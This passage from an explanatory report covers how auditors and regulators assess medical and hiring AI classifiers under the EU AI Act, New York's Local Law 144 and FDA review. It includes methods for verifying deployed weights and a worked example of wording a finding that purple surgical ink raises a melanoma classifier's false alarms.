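- where the training data came from, how the owner selected and cleaned them, and how people labelled them
- signed and dated test reports, with the test logs
- accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the owner intends the system to be used
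- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk

An auditor without the images could still learn to look for ink from a description of how they were collected. But owners prepare the file containing this description for notified bodies and authorities, not for the public. Small and medium-sized companies, which include many makers of medical AI, can use a simplified form that notified bodies must accept.

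### Whether evidence from activations counts

Annex IV, Annex VII and Article 74 do not mention activations, so an owner can complete the required file without examining any. An authority also has no specific right to a record of them.

Under the Act, a notified body's power to ask for further evidence is broad enough to include an analysis of activations, and a body that obtains the weights can compute the activations itself. These provisions don't specify how much weight the results should carry. Technical standards could settle this, since a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply.

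A notified body would find it hard to justify requesting the weights just to look for an ink shortcut. It would not have exhausted other means, because it could count the inked images in the training data and test the classifier on lesions with and without ink. It would have a better case if it suspected a planted trigger, which the data and ordinary tests may not reveal.

Annex IV also requires documentation of the technical measures that help users interpret the classifier's outputs. An owner might supply heatmaps or a description of the classifier's mechanism, but these can change with the analyst's choices. Germany's BSI doubts that explanation methods are reliable enough for official assessments.

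### New York's hiring audits and US medical devices

New York City requires an outside audit of automated tools that screen job candidates, while European companies can assess such tools themselves. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer can't use one unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex and ethnic group, then divides it by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 80 women, the rates are 50% and 37.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

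The calculation uses only the tool's outputs and the candidates' groups, so a finding from activations would not change the ratio. The ratio also does not account for whether rejected candidates were suitable, so it can't show an error rate. The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law's scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

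The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical classifiers itself. Most reach the market after the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software that interprets medical images, the main evidence is a test of accuracy against confirmed diagnoses, often with a study of how doctors perform with and without the software. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asked manufacturers to describe their training data and report performance for subgroups of patients. This information could expose a hidden subgroup if the manufacturer chose the right groups. A shortcut the classifier learned could still go unnoticed if it also appeared in the test images.

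Both regimes judge a classifier mainly by its outputs, so evidence from activations is most useful for deciding which output tests to ask for.

### Proposals for classifiers and for frontier models

US proposals from 2026 cover AI systems ranging from simple, single-use ones to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, some would require independent audits for particular uses, and others would create organisations that certify models against specific claims. Other proposals would create a government body to approve systems before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies. The group warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It adds in a companion paper, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), that it is still very difficult to build evaluations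 that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Some of the most prominent measures concern frontier models only. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, compares the future auditors of these models to accounting firms that check safety procedures and legal compliance. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) concerns commitments by leading AI companies to let outside evaluators see their operations. These measures and commitments do not necessarily give an auditor the right to inspect a melanoma classifier, a much smaller system with one purpose.

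The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have selected. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. In the EU, a notified body needs official authorisation, but the owner still chooses which authorised body to use.

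### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor can identify a file of weights by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The auditor can't tell from the hash whether the owner's product uses that file.

The weights are also only part of the product. Changing the threshold of SSL-AASIST, the audio detector, removed most of its errors on new speech without changing the weights. An auditor of a skin-lesion classifier should therefore also record the threshold, the software version and the code that crops, resizes and colour-corrects the photographs.

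To check that the product runs the supplied weights, the auditor can submit images through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those from the weights. The images should be new to the owner. If the product shows its scores, a few images will usually reveal a different model. If it shows only labels, the auditor needs more images or better-chosen ones. If a replacement model labels 1% of images differently from the original, a random sample of 299 images has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

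With the weights, the auditor can choose images whose logits are close to the threshold. If retraining shifts each image's logit by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, an image whose logit is 2 above the threshold has about a 0.003% chance of getting a different answer, compared with 42% for one that is only 0.1 above. If the shifts are independent, ten images of the second kind have a 99.6% chance of revealing the change. Images even closer to the threshold would be more sensitive, but their answers might also change because of harmless rounding differences between processors. Compressing a model to run on a phone can cause larger differences, so the auditor should ask the owner about a mismatch before accusing them of anything.

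The auditor can repeat this test after the audit to check whether the classifier has changed. Using some new images each time makes it harder for the owner to store the expected answers. A cryptographic proof can also link an answer to a committed set of weights, if the owner agrees to produce one.

The Act requires a new official assessment after a substantial modification, but not every change in the weights counts as one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a classifier keeps learning after release, changes that the owner planned and documented in advance don't count. The FDA can similarly approve a plan for future changes. A classifier's official approval may therefore remain valid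 after an auditor's findings about its activations are out of date.

### Working in the owner's environment

An owner who won't hand over the weights may still give the auditor white-box access by letting the auditor use a secured computer, on site or remotely, to run any computation on them. Access is much less useful if the auditor can run only a fixed set of the owner's tools.

The auditor needs to bring code and a reference set of images, and should ask the owner to fix the weights and record their hash before the images arrive. The owner controls the computer and could make it return false activations. The auditor can partly check for this by comparing the session's outputs with those of the public product, but the owner could return false activations alongside genuine outputs. Having an independent party operate the computer would be a better safeguard.

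Owners have legitimate reasons to limit what the auditor takes away. In a two-class ResNet-50, anyone with the final activations and logits for 2,049 suitable images can solve for the output layer's weights exactly. Those weights are a tiny share of the network's total, but an owner may still reasonably object to the export of every activation. The auditor can usually support a finding with less: the code, the settings, the hash, each image's score before and after a change, and summary results from the activations. The two sides should agree on this list beforehand, because an auditor who leaves with only a conclusion can't defend it later.

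### Wording a finding about ink

Suppose an auditor has the weights of a melanoma classifier but not its training data. Two clinics supply photographs of 200 benign moles, with each mole photographed twice without ink and once with it. At the owner's threshold, the classifier flags 24 moles in the first clean photographs and 58 in the inked ones. Ink adds 36 false alarms and removes two. The second clean photographs add three false alarms and remove three, so the total stays at 24.

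The false-alarm rate rises by 17 percentage points, from 12% to 29%. Because the same moles appear in both sets, the standard error depends on the moles whose answers changed. It is √(36 + 2 − 34²/200)/200, or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 23 points.

The auditor then removes an ink direction, computed from other images, from the last layer's activations. This corrects 21 of the 36 added false alarms. Removing any one of 100 control directions, based on differences between random pairs of reference images, corrects at most four. The classifier misses three of the auditor's 40 melanomas without ink and two with it.

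It would be tempting to write that the classifier learned from biased training data to treat ink as a sign of cancer, and is unsafe for inked lesions. The auditor has not seen the training data, so the explanation is a guess. Whether the classifier is unsafe depends on how often clinics use ink and what happens to patients after a false alarm. The evidence supports a more limited finding:

> In October 2026, the auditor tested version 3.2 of the classifier at the owner's threshold. On 200 benign moles from two clinics, purple surgical ink increased false alarms from 24 to 58, a rise of 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 11 to 23). Retaking the photographs without ink produced no net change in false alarms. The ink therefore caused additional false alarms in this sample. Tests that altered the activations suggest that part of the effect passes through one direction in the last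 layer. The auditor did not have the training data and does not know why the classifier responds to ink. The sample contained too few melanomas to show whether ink affects missed cases. The auditor did not measure how often clinics photograph inked lesions, so these figures are not an error rate for the classifier in use.

The sentence about activations is deliberately weaker than the one about false alarms, because another direction might have worked as well and the intervention left 15 of the added errors uncorrected. The main finding would stand without it.

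Readers also need some information about the audit itself:

- who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the owner could edit the report
- what access the auditor requested, what the owner refused and the reasons given
- the hash of the weights, and the result of the comparison with the public product
- where the reference images came from, and who made the diagnoses
- every feature and method the auditor tried, including those that found nothing

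Once the high-risk rules cover the classifier, the auditor could send this finding to the market surveillance authority as a complaint. The authority could then use its access to the training data to test the explanation the auditor had to leave out, by counting the inked images in each class.
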